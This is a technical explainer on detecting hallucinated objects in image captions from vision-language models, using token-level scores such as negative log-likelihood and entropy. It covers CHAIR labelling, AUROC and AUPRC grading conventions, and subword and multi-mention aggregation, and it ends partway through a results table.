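# Token confidence and entropy as signs of hallucinated objects in image captions

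## What counts as a hallucinated object, and how are detectors of it graded?

A hallucinated object is something a caption mentions that the image does not show. Many captions are written by vision-language models, which are AI models that take an image and text as input and write text. When a user supplies a photograph and an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail", the model returns a few sentences, which may include hallucinated objects. Older captioning systems had the same problem. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found at least one hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the system. These errors matter most to readers who cannot check the image, such as blind people who rely on captions.

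The model computes a probability for every word it writes. These probabilities could help detect hallucinated objects with little extra computation if the model is less confident about the objects it invents. Testing this idea requires a rule for deciding which objects in a caption are hallucinated and a measure of how well a score separates them from real ones.

### How a model writes a caption

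*GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder computes a list of numbers for each small patch of the image. LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in this research, uses 576 patches per image. The connector converts the lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches together with the instruction and starts writing.

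A captioning model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) writes the probability of a candidate token t as p(t | x, q, s), where x is the image, q is the prompt and s is the text generated so far. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to s, and the step repeats until the caption ends. Since s is part of the input, the earlier text can make the model more likely to name an object regardless of what the image shows.

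Suppose a photograph shows a man on a bench outside a shop, with a dog at his feet and a bicycle against the wall. A model writes:

> A man sits on a bench with his dog. A bicycle leans against the wall, and a backpack lies on the ground.

There is no backpack. Just before that word, the model had written "and a", and its distribution over the next token might have been 0.40 for "backpack", 0.25 for "bag", 0.15 for "helmet" and 0.10 for "basket", with the last 0.10 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. (The numbers are made up, and each of these words counts as one token to keep things simple.)

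The decoding rule determines which token comes next. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "backpack" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities and would write "bag" one time in four. Nucleus sampling is a variant that first discards the least likely tokens. With a cutoff of 0.8, it would draw only from "backpack", "bag" and "helmet". Beam search keeps several partial captions and returns the one with the highest combined probability, so it may pass over the top token at one step if doing so leads to a more probable caption.

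In tests by Fieback and colleagues, the decoding rule changed how often models hallucinated. For InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, 10.4% of mentioned objects were hallucinated under nucleus sampling and 7.6% under beam search. More recently, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *HaloProbe*. Across greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and beam search, the rate was between 15.2% and 15.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and between 7.9% and 8.4% for the newer Qwen3-VL. The rule still matters when using token probabilities, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling sometimes picks one with a low probability.

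### How CHAIR labels objects

Most researchers label objects as real or hallucinated using CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people outlined and named objects from 80 everyday categories. People also wrote captions for the photographs.

The program first splits the model's caption into words and turns plurals into singulars. It looks each word up in a list of synonyms that maps it to one of the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as "person". It handles two-word names separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as "dog". Next, the program lists the categories that are in the image, which are those that annotators outlined plus those that the same lookup finds in the human captions. A category counts as hallucinated if the model mentioned it but it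 is not on this list.

Rohrbach and colleagues needed both COCO's object outlines and human captions to determine which objects were in an image. The outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, while people writing captions call either one a "table". Human captions also leave out much of what is in a scene. With only one of the two sources, CHAIR reported more hallucinations, and most of the extra reports were wrong.

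CHAIR gives these labels for the caption about the man and his dog. The last column adds an invented example of the probability the model gave each word as it wrote it.

| Word | COCO category | In the image? | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | person | yes | real | 0.80 |
| bench | bench | yes | real | 0.60 |
| dog | dog | yes | real | 0.75 |
| bicycle | bicycle | yes | real | 0.35 |
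| backpack | backpack | no | hallucinated | 0.40 |

"Wall" and "ground" match none of CHAIR's object categories, so CHAIR skips them. It would also have skipped "helmet" and missed that hallucination. To address this limitation, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed *ALOHa*, an open-vocabulary measure.

CHAIR yields two rates, one per object and one per caption:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

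CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

In the example, CHAIR_i is 1/5 (20%) and CHAIR_s is 1/1 (100%). If we add a second caption that mentions three objects, all real, CHAIR_i falls to 1/8 (12.5%) and CHAIR_s falls to 1/2 (50%).

The per-caption rate depends heavily on length, because a long caption has more chances to include an error. The worst system in the 2018 comparison hallucinated 12.6% of its objects, and 17.7% of its captions had an error. LLaVA-1.5, which writes long captions, hallucinated 15.2% of its objects in the greedy runs by Zohrabi and colleagues, and 51.6% of its captions had an error. (Qwen3-VL did better, at 8.0% and 24.8%.) *THRONE* (2024), a later hallucination benchmark, objects that CHAIR_s doesn't distinguish a caption with one hallucination from a caption with many. A model can also improve both rates by mentioning fewer objects,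 so *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) recommends reporting recall next to them, which is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

Even the per-object rate depends on what the researcher counts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, also ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on COCO with greedy decoding, but 25.1% of its objects were hallucinated, compared with the 15.2% reported above. The rate is probably higher because they counted only the first mention of each object. Zohrabi and colleagues found that captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, so dropping the repeats removes mostly real mentions.

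### Where CHAIR gets it wrong

CHAIR matches words and ignores context. Chen and colleagues found that it counted the colour "orange" as the fruit, which made Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 seem to hallucinate oranges very often. They dropped the word from their main results.

Hypothetical remarks cause a similar problem. If a caption of an empty park adds that people would enjoy a picnic there, CHAIR records a hallucination because the annotations contain no person. The same can happen when a caption correctly quotes the word "cat" from a sign or a T-shirt, because CHAIR counts the word as a mention of a cat.

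All of these errors make CHAIR label correct words as hallucinations. CHAIR can also miss real hallucinations, because it checks whether a category is present but not how many instances there are. If the model had wrongly written that a second man stands behind the bench, CHAIR would have found "person" in the annotations and labelled the second man real.

### Grading a detector

A detector gives each object a score, and a higher score means the object is more likely to be hallucinated. Accuracy, the share of objects labeled correctly, is nearly useless for grading detectors because most objects are real. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that calling every object real scores over 84%. Fieback and colleagues trained a small classifier using only the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) at the object word. For InstructBLIP, the classifier reached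 89.5% accuracy, while calling every object real would have reached about 89.6%.

AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated object a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of hallucinated objects caught against the share of real objects wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging changes. That entropy classifier had an AUROC of 65.5%, so entropy did carry some information that accuracy did not reflect.

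In the example, a detector that treats less probable words as more suspect ranks the backpack, at 0.40, as more suspect than the man, the dog and the bench, but less suspect than the bicycle, at 0.35. It gets three of the four pairs right, for an AUROC of 75%.

Labelling errors distort this number. Suppose that a share a of the objects labelled hallucinated are really fine, that a share b of those labelled real are really invented, and that the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then

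measured AUROC − 50% = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 50%)

If a fifth of the objects labeled as hallucinations are not hallucinations and all other labels are correct, a detector with a true AUROC of 80% will measure 74%. Random labeling errors make every detector look worse than it is but don't change their ranking. Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying. For instance, if captions tend to end with remarks about hypothetical people, and those people are labeled as hallucinations, a detector that flags late words will get credit for catching hallucinations that never happened.

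Chen and colleagues checked for this by asking another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of the words in the captions really referred to objects in the image. For three of their six main models, this removed 10–15% of the objects, and the detectors' relative performance stayed much the same. This suggests that words wrongly counted as objects did not distort the comparison much. But Claude did not see the images, so it could not find a miscounted second man or an object that the annotators had missed.

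The other common grade is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated objects that the detector flags. AUPRC averages the precision over all levels of recall. In the example, the detector flags the bicycle first, which is a false alarm, and then the backpack. When it catches the only hallucinated object, half of its flags are right, so its AUPRC is 50%. Random guessing would score about 20% on a large set with the same mix, because one object in five is hallucinated.

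That calculation treats "hallucinated" as the positive class, the one the detector is meant to find. Some researchers treat "real" as the positive class instead, so the detector picks the most probable words first. The man, the dog and the bench are all real, so precision is 100% at each of them. The backpack is a mistake, so precision falls to four out of five, or 80%, at the bicycle, the last real object. The average over the four real objects is 95%, and guessing would score 80%. Swapping the classes therefore raises the same detector's AUPRC from 50% to 95%, but its AUROC is still 75% because every pairwise comparison stays the same.

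Published results differ in this way. Both groups in the table below tested negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. NLL rises as the probability of the written token falls. Objects365 is a second image collection, with 365 categories.

| Study | Positive class | AUROC, COCO | AUPRC, COCO | AUROC, Objects365 | AUPRC, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | hallucinated | 72.4% | 47.2% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
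| Park and Li | real | 63.7% | 84.9% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

On COCO, the AUPRC of 47.2% from Chen and colleagues is a stronger result than Park and Li's 84.9% when each is compared with guessing. Guessing scores 25.1% in the work of Chen and colleagues, and it would score around 75% for Park and Li if their captions had a similar mix of objects. On Objects365, the two AUPRC figures move in opposite directions. Hallucinated objects are more common there (39.2% in the count by Chen and colleagues), which raises the score for guessing under Chen and colleagues' convention and lowers it under Park and Li's. AUROC fell slightly in both studies.

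The convention also affects recall and related scores. Zohrabi and colleagues count real objects as positive, so the 95.8% recall of their detector, HaloProbe, is the share of real objects it let through, not the share of hallucinations it caught. HaloProbe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 94.1%, but a detector that let everything through would get about 91%.

Swapping the classes cannot explain why the AUROC for NLL on COCO is 72.4% in one study and 63.7% in the other. Chen and colleagues matched words to tokens more carefully, so that a search for "table" would not stop at "tablecloth", but they doubt that this matters much in tests like these. Since the AUROC for the same score on the same model differs by almost nine points between the two studies, it is safest to compare detectors within a single study.

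## How is a token distribution turned into a score for an object?

A detector needs one score per object, but the model produces tens of thousands of probabilities per token. An object's name may also span several tokens or appear several times in the caption. Researchers must therefore choose which part of the distribution to use and how to combine the results over tokens and mentions. Papers that report results for "entropy" or "confidence" do not all make the same choices.

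### Five scores

For each token in its vocabulary, the model first computes a raw number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) ÷ Σ exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Output-only scores use just these logits and probabilities. In the formulas below, w is the token the decoding rule picked, and p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities.

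| Score | Formula | What it measures | Value at "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | −log p(w) | how improbable the written token was | 0.92 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(v) log p(v) | how widely the probability is spread | 1.92 |
| Maximum softmax probability | p₁ | how probable the top token was | 0.40 |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | the top token's lead over the runner-up | 0.15 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_v) | the overall size of the logits | needs the logits |

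The last column uses the invented distribution from the backpack example (0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 for the top four tokens), with the remaining 0.10 split among 100 tokens at 0.001 each. The logarithms are natural, so NLL and entropy are in nats. High values of either mean low confidence. The maximum softmax probability and the margin rise with confidence, so a hallucination detector reverses their sign.

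NLL depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote, while entropy is the expected NLL of a token drawn from the whole distribution. Unlikely tokens can affect entropy considerably. In the example, the 100 rare tokens together have a tenth of the probability but contribute 0.69 of the 1.92 nats.

Energy contains information that the probabilities do not, because adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers first proposed it for recognising inputs unlike a model's training data, where low energy indicates a familiar input. Since NLL = −energy − z_w, a word can have low energy and still be improbable if other tokens also have large logits.

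Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, tested how well four of these scores separate real objects from hallucinated ones on OFA, a captioning model with 930 million parameters. The scores were the written token's logit, its softmax probability (which ranks objects exactly as NLL does), the entropy and the energy. Softmax probability did best, with an AUPRC of 99.07%, but guessing would have scored about 98.3% because real objects were the positive class and made up 98.3% of the objects. A small network that they trained to judge each token reached 99.48%. The difference was larger at strict thresholds. At 99.5% precision, the trained network still accepted about 60% of the real objects, while none of the four simple scores could reach that precision.

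Later comparisons on vision-language models mostly stop at NLL and entropy.

### When NLL and entropy disagree

Suppose a model has written "A man sits on a bench with his" and gives the next token a probability of 0.90 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.05 for "bag". Sampling draws "cat". The NLL is high, at −log 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. The entropy is only about 0.4 nats, because the model strongly favoured one token. The maximum softmax probability (0.90) and the margin (0.85) also indicate a confident step. Of these four scores, only NLL would flag "cat", because the other three would have been the same if the model had written "dog".

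Entropy can also vary while NLL stays the same. If the written token has a probability of 0.50, its NLL is 0.69 nats however the remaining probability is distributed. The entropy is also 0.69 nats if one other token has all of the remaining probability, but 4.15 nats if a thousand tokens share it equally.

NLL and entropy are easy to confuse in the literature. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) defines an object's uncertainty score as −log p, which is NLL. It later calls the same formula "the entropy of each token" when explaining how its correction method, LURE, picks out doubtful nouns. Implementing the textbook definition of entropy will therefore not reproduce LURE's score.

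The confusion persists in *Instruction Lens Score* (2026). In the text, Lai, Lu and colleagues credit NLL to LURE and entropy to a 2021 paper, but their main results table gives the 2021 paper's venue for NLL and LURE's venue for entropy. It is unclear whether they swapped only the labels or the results too.

Greedy decoding removes much of the difference between these scores. It always picks the most probable token, so NLL becomes −log p₁. NLL and the maximum softmax probability then rank objects identically and have the same AUROC. Entropy and margin can still differ from them, but p₁ limits both, and the limits are tighter when p₁ is high. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and p₁ at 0.95, the margin must lie between 0.90 and 0.95 and the entropy between 0.20 and 0.72 nats. With p₁ at 0.40, the margin can be anything from 0 to almost 0.40, and the entropy anything from 1.05 to 6.90 nats.

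Entropy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) differ little in practice. Chen and colleagues, who used greedy decoding, found that entropy had a higher AUROC than NLL on all six of their main models, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. Park and Li, also using greedy decoding, found gaps of at most 1.4 points on five models they added to their main comparison, and entropy did not always do better. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, found gaps of 0.6 to 1.8 points on COCO captions from three models.

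Lai and colleagues' results are the exception. For InstructBLIP on COCO, they report an AUROC of 78.4% for NLL and 67.8% for entropy, whereas Chen and colleagues report entropy 1.4 points ahead of NLL on the same model. Swapped rows would explain the direction of the gap but not its size. Sampling the captions or computing entropy differently could produce a gap like this.

Sampling also requires a choice between scoring a word before or after the decoding rule changes the distribution. In the backpack example, nucleus sampling rescales the probabilities of the three tokens it keeps so that they add up to 1. This raises the probability of "backpack" from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowers its NLL from 0.92 to 0.69 nats, although the model's original distribution is unchanged.

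### Words made of several tokens

Common names such as "dog" usually fit in one token, but longer names often take several. Suppose a model writes "refrigerator" as three tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.99 and 1.00. Almost all the uncertainty is in the first token, where the model might have started "oven" or "cabinet" instead. The other two tokens only complete the word.

Now suppose that "skateboard" and "skis" start with the same token, "sk". The model is fairly sure of "sk" (0.80), less sure that "ate" comes next (0.40), and certain of "board" (1.00). These numbers are invented too. The usual ways of combining them give:

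| Rule | "refrigerator" (0.30, 0.99, 1.00) | "skateboard" (0.80, 0.40, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.297 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The mean is the least suitable way to combine raw probabilities. It makes "refrigerator" look safe, with a score of 0.76, because two of its three tokens were easy to predict once the word had begun. A one-token word with the same first-token probability would have scored 0.30. "Mean" is also ambiguous, since averaging the three NLLs instead gives 0.40 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67.

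The first-token, minimum and product scores agree for the refrigerator, but the first-token score misses the model's uncertainty about the skateboard. That uncertainty is between two different objects and arises at the second token. Entropy has the same problem if the detector computes it only at the word's first token.

Even so, Park and Li, Chen and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues all use the first token. Park and Li reason that it often captures the core meaning of the word, while the other two groups say they follow earlier work. Using the first token also gives each object a single position in the caption, which makes it easier to compare NLL with scores based on attention or hidden states at the same position.

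Park and Li tested the choice of token on their own detector, GLSim, rather than on NLL. GLSim measures the similarity between a word's internal representation and those of the image and prompt. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, its AUROC was 83.7% with the first token, 83.3% with the last and 83.4% with the average over all tokens. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 84.8%, 84.0% and 84.2%. The differences are unlikely to be this small for NLL, because the last token of a long word often has a probability close to 1 whether or not the object is there, even though its internal representation may still represent the object well.

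The appendix to *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* compares ways of combining the scores of an object's tokens. On validation data, taking the minimum worked best for softmax probability, and averaging worked best for the trained network's score. The softmax result fits the examples above, since easily predicted tokens that complete a word's spelling raise the average probability but don't change the minimum. The trained network sees the whole caption, including the words after each token, so its score for a later token may still be informative about the object. The appendix doesn't report how large the differences were.

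For output-only scores, some evidence supports taking the minimum over an object's tokens, while using the first token is mainly a convention. The choice may matter little on COCO if most objects in the captions have one-token names. It should matter more for a larger set of categories with rarer names.

### The probability of a whole word

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the token sequence, but that sequence is not always a complete word. Most current language models attach the space to the front of a token, so a token shows where a word begins but not where it ends. The probability of " mat" therefore includes the probability of every longer word that starts with " mat".

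Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can give the word a misleading probability. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, illustrate this with the sentences "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". The model splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the product for "matron" can never be higher than the probability of "mat", although "matron" makes far more sense here. The probabilities of different words can also sum to more than 1. If a model assigns a probability of 1 to " mat" and then 1 to "ron", "mat" and "matron" each get a probability of 1, for a sum of 2.

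The same year, Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived the same correction:

P(word) = product of its token probabilities × P(a new word starts after it) ÷ P(a new word starts before it)

Each added term sums the probabilities of the tokens that can start a word, which the model already computed while writing the caption. Suppose a model gives "table" a probability of 0.60, and after "table" it gives 0.30 to "cloth" and 0.70 to tokens that start a new word, counting punctuation as a word. If the token in the position of "table" was certain to start a new word, the corrected probability is 0.60 × 0.70, or 0.42. The NLL rises from 0.51 to 0.87 nats because the original 0.60 included the probability of "tablecloth".

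Different token sequences can spell the same word. In Pimentel and Meister's example, a tokenizer may normally split "probability" into "prob" and "ability", but a model could also spell it letter by letter. Strictly, the word's probability is the sum over all such spellings, though a model trained on the standard split should give the others very little probability.

Both papers use language models to study human language, and neither tests hallucination detection. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses with corrected probabilities, the measurements changed by statistically significant amounts but the conclusions stayed the same. In hallucination detection, the correction would matter most for object names that begin longer words, as "table" does. First-token scores have the same problem to a greater degree, because they include the probability of every word that shares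 the first token. Even a correct word probability is not the probability that the object is present, because synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" split the probability at the same position.

### Finding the right tokens

CHAIR labels words, but the model assigns probabilities to tokens, so a program has to match each labeled word to its tokens. A simple search for the object's name can match the wrong word, such as "tablecloth" instead of "table", and the detector then gives the object the score of a different word.

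Spaces also cause problems. Some tokenizers drop them when converting tokens back into text, so "a calm animal" becomes "acalmanimal" and a search for "man" finds a false match.

To avoid such errors, Chen and colleagues accept a match only if the word has a space or punctuation mark on each side, allowing for plurals. Where the tokenizer drops spaces, they compare the neighbouring words with those in the original caption. If a match fails these checks, the program tries the next occurrence. They acknowledge that some errors remain.

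A program can also find the right token but read the wrong distribution, because the model's output at each position is a distribution over the next token. In "his dog", the distribution that produced "dog" is the output at "his", and the output at "dog" predicts the token after it.

The detector also needs a rule for object names of two or more words. If it scores only the first token of "hot dog", it measures confidence in "hot", which could equally have led to "hot chocolate". Taking the minimum confidence over both words would catch any doubt about "dog". For "traffic light", the first word is probably enough, because few other object names begin with "traffic".

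Uncertainty about an object can also appear in the probabilities of words outside its name. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.10 and then gives "umbrella" 0.85, since few other likely objects start with a vowel. The score at "umbrella" is high, although the model was unlikely to choose "an". One remedy is to score the whole phrase, and Park and Li averaged GLSim over phrases such as "a red car" when they tested it on wrong attributes. But averaging probabilities over a phrase mixes uncertainty about the object with uncertainty about its colour or the article.

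### Objects mentioned more than once

A caption may mention a backpack that isn't in the image and then add that "the backpack is blue". Suppose the first mention has a probability of 0.40 and the second 0.90. The second is higher because the word is already in the text, so it is weak evidence that the image contains a backpack. Averaging the two gives 0.65, which makes the backpack seem more likely to be real only because the model mentioned it again.

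Park and Li score only the first mention of each object, as do Chen and colleagues, who expect hallucination scores to be highest there and argue that users mainly want to know whether an object is hallucinated at all. This rule also gives each object equal weight.

Counting every mention of an object adds mostly mentions of real objects, which the model tends to write with confidence. These are easy to classify, so they could raise a detector's AUROC without helping it catch more hallucinations. Repeated hallucinations would tend to lower the AUROC, because the detector would also have to classify confident mentions of objects that are not in the image.

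"First mention" also needs a definition, because it can mean the first occurrence of each word or of each CHAIR category. If a caption says "man" and later "person", a program would score both words under the first definition and only "man" under the second.

### From objects to a caption

Some uses require a score for the whole caption, such as choosing among several drafts. Petryk and colleagues describe combining token scores over all or part of a caption by taking their minimum or average. They leave out the end-of-caption token because its probability is often less reliable than those of the tokens before it.

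Winoground is a set of 400 examples, each with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. When each caption was scored by the average over all its tokens, OFA picked the right image for both captions in 27.0% of the examples, compared with 25% for guessing. In a separate test of verbs, scoring only the verb identified the right one of two images 89.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two tasks are too different to show that scoring a single word is better than averaging over the caption.

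An average over all tokens is a weak sign of hallucinated objects because one low-confidence object barely changes it. The caption about the man and his dog has 22 words, and only five of them name COCO objects. If the probability of "backpack" fell from 0.40 to 0.04, the average over the caption would fall by less than 0.02. When Petryk and colleagues select among drafts to reduce hallucinations, they therefore look only at the object words and reject a draft if the confidence for any object falls below a threshold. This amounts to scoring the caption by the lowest confidence among its objects.

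That rule can correctly reject a caption while misjudging the objects in it. In the example, a threshold of 0.38 rejects the caption because the bicycle has a score of 0.35, but the bicycle is real. The hallucinated backpack has a score of 0.40 and passes. A test on whole captions would still count this as a success, because the caption does contain a hallucination.

Longer captions are also more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a threshold wrongly flags 5% of real objects and the errors are independent, it rejects 5% of correct captions that mention one object and 40% of those that mention ten. OFA's captions are typically a single short sentence, so a threshold that suits them could reject a large share of the correct paragraphs that newer models write.

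## Do hallucinated objects get lower confidence than real ones?

On average, hallucinated objects get lower confidence than real ones. Researchers have found lower probabilities or higher entropies for hallucinated objects both in older captioning systems and in vision-language models from 2026. But the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. On a typical recent model, a threshold that catches half of the hallucinated objects also flags a larger number of real ones.

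### Early captioning systems

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained four captioning models on COCO. They sorted the object words in the captions into bins by entropy and found that the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy for all four models. The transformer hallucinated least overall but had the highest hallucination rate at high entropy, which is possible if few of its object words had high entropy.

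They found the same pattern for verbs. For each model, they checked 400 captions by hand for verbs that did not fit the image, such as "eating" when nobody is eating. The table gives the share of unsuitable verbs at each entropy level. FC, Att2In and BUTD are the three older designs.

| Entropy at the verb | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
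| 0.8–1.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| 2.4–3.2 | 12.9% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| 3.2–4.0 | 15.7% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 12.0% |
| above 4.0 | 31.0% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 43.8% |

Low entropy was a good sign that a verb was right, but high entropy was a much poorer sign that it was wrong, since most verbs fitted the image even in the highest-entropy bin.

Objects can behave the same way, as some hand-picked examples from BUTD show. The model's entropy for the word "motorcycle" was 0.58 when the motorcycle was in a parking lot and 4.80 when it was covered in vines. Its entropy for "cake" was 0.09 for a wedding cake and 5.29 for an image in which candles in the background looked like a cake. The real motorcycle covered in vines had a similar entropy to the hallucinated cake.

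Xiao and Wang also explain why entropy cannot track hallucination exactly. At each step, entropy adds up contributions from both the tokens that suit the image and those that don't. If a model divides its probability equally between "couch" and "sofa" and the image shows one, the entropy is 0.69 nats but there is no risk of a hallucination. But an unsuitable token with a probability of 0.99 contributes only 0.01 nats, although the model is almost certain to hallucinate.

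### Uncertainty within and between models

Xiao and Wang then split entropy into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data: several words may fit an image equally well, and more training would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which may not have learned enough to know what the image shows. To estimate them, they trained several copies of each model and compared the copies' predictions:

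total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average of the copies' entropies

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Suppose there are three copies of the model and three possible words. If every copy gives each word a probability of one third, the total uncertainty is 1.10 nats, and all of it is aleatoric because the copies' predictions are identical. Now suppose each copy gives 0.98 to a different word and 0.01 to each of the others. The average prediction is the same, so the total is still 1.10 nats. But each copy's own entropy is only 0.11 nats. The remaining 0.99 nats are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the disagreement between the copies' confident predictions.

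The epistemic part had the stronger correlation with hallucination for all four models. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

| Model | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Att2In | 0.360 | 0.268 |
| BUTD | 0.334 | 0.228 |
| Transformer | 0.269 | 0.131 |

When hallucinations are rare, correlation understates how well a score separates hallucinated objects from real ones. Xiao and Wang call these correlations weak, but only about 5.5% of the objects in BUTD's captions were hallucinated. If BUTD's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for real objects and one for hallucinated ones, a correlation of 0.334 would correspond to an AUROC of about 86%, and 0.228 to about 77%. These conversions are rough because uncertainty scores are often lopsided.

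The result is unfavorable for detectors that use a single model's probabilities, because one model's entropy is only one term in the aleatoric average, which was the less informative part of the uncertainty. Measuring the epistemic part requires several trained copies of the model. Xiao and Wang trained five copies of each small captioning model and also used them to steer beam search. Training five copies of a model with billions of parameters would cost far more than most other ways of checking a caption.

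### Uncertainty in LURE

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues computed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of objects in descriptions of 200 COCO images by the vision-language model MiniGPT-4, to motivate their correction method, LURE. Most hallucinated objects had a high NLL, meaning low confidence, while real objects more often had a low NLL. The result is a plot of the two distributions for one model, which doesn't show how well NLL would work as a detector.

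Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, Theorem 2.2, which replaces the vision-language model with a set of simple classifiers. Each classifier decides whether one object, k, is present. It receives a list of d numbers, or features, that follow a normal distribution around μ when the object is present and around −μ when it is absent. The object is present half the time. The classifier averages its n training examples, after flipping the sign of those without the object, and compares new features with that average. The proof gives its error rate, for large d, as

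error = Φ(−‖μ‖² ÷ √(‖μ‖² + d/n))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. A larger ‖μ‖ makes the object easier to recognise, and a larger n brings the average closer to μ.

The theorem compares two training sets of the same size. The first includes every object equally often. The second includes only objects whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. An object's score is −log of the average probability the classifier gives it when it is present. According to the theorem, the second set leads to an average error no higher than the first set does.

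This claim is about which objects to include in training. It does not show that a caption's low-probability objects are more likely to be hallucinated, which was the pattern in the plot. The classifiers write no text and have no language prior, and their features follow a distribution chosen to make the calculation easy.

The argument is also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues say the theorem shows the benefit of sampling "more certain objects", but the second training set contains the uncertain ones. One step of the proof gives more examples to objects with a large ‖μ‖, but the conclusion relies on giving more to those with a small ‖μ‖. The cause seems to be a wrong sign in the probability formula. With the sign corrected, the uncertain objects are the hard ones, and the step agrees with the conclusion.

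Even then, giving hard objects more examples does not always reduce the average error. For two objects with ‖μ‖² of 4 and 0.1, and d/n of 1 for both, the formula above gives an average error of 24.9%. Moving half of the first object's examples to the second raises it to 25.3%, because the second object is so hard that extra examples barely help. If the threshold is taken literally, objects below it would get no training examples.

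The evidence from LURE is therefore the plot, and the theorem adds little to it.

### Naming objects in boxes

In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked at entropy in a different task. They drew red boxes around five objects in an image and asked the model to name each one from a list of 50 classes. To rule out formatting mistakes, they supplied the answer template and let the model fill in only the names. For LLaVA-13B, entropy at the first token of a name tended to be higher when the name was wrong.

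Every box in this task contains an object, so the errors are wrong names for real objects rather than invented objects. These errors are also much more common than errors in captions. When the researchers chose the five objects at random in images from outside the training data, LLaVA-13B named only 27.4% of them correctly.

Objects named later in a caption are more often hallucinated, so a score could look informative only because it changes with position. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that an object's place in the list of answers had little effect on errors, yet entropy still differed between right and wrong names. This suggests that entropy reflects more than position, which makes the result useful for captions too.

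### Results on recent models

By 2026, output-only scores mostly served as baselines for more complex detectors. For example, *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, maximum softmax probability, margin and energy as baselines for a detector that measures how widely the model's attention spreads over the image.

The most detailed results for NLL and entropy come from a comparison Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. They took 5,000 random images from COCO's validation set and gave six open models the prompt "Describe this image in detail". The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 512 tokens. The researchers used CHAIR to label each object as real or hallucinated, and took its score from the first token of its first mention. They later added Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, newer versions of two of the models.

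In the table, the hallucinated share is also the AUPRC that guessing would get. The averages cover the six main models.

| Model | Hallucinated share | NLL AUROC | Entropy AUROC | NLL AUPRC | Entropy AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 47.2% | 46.4% |
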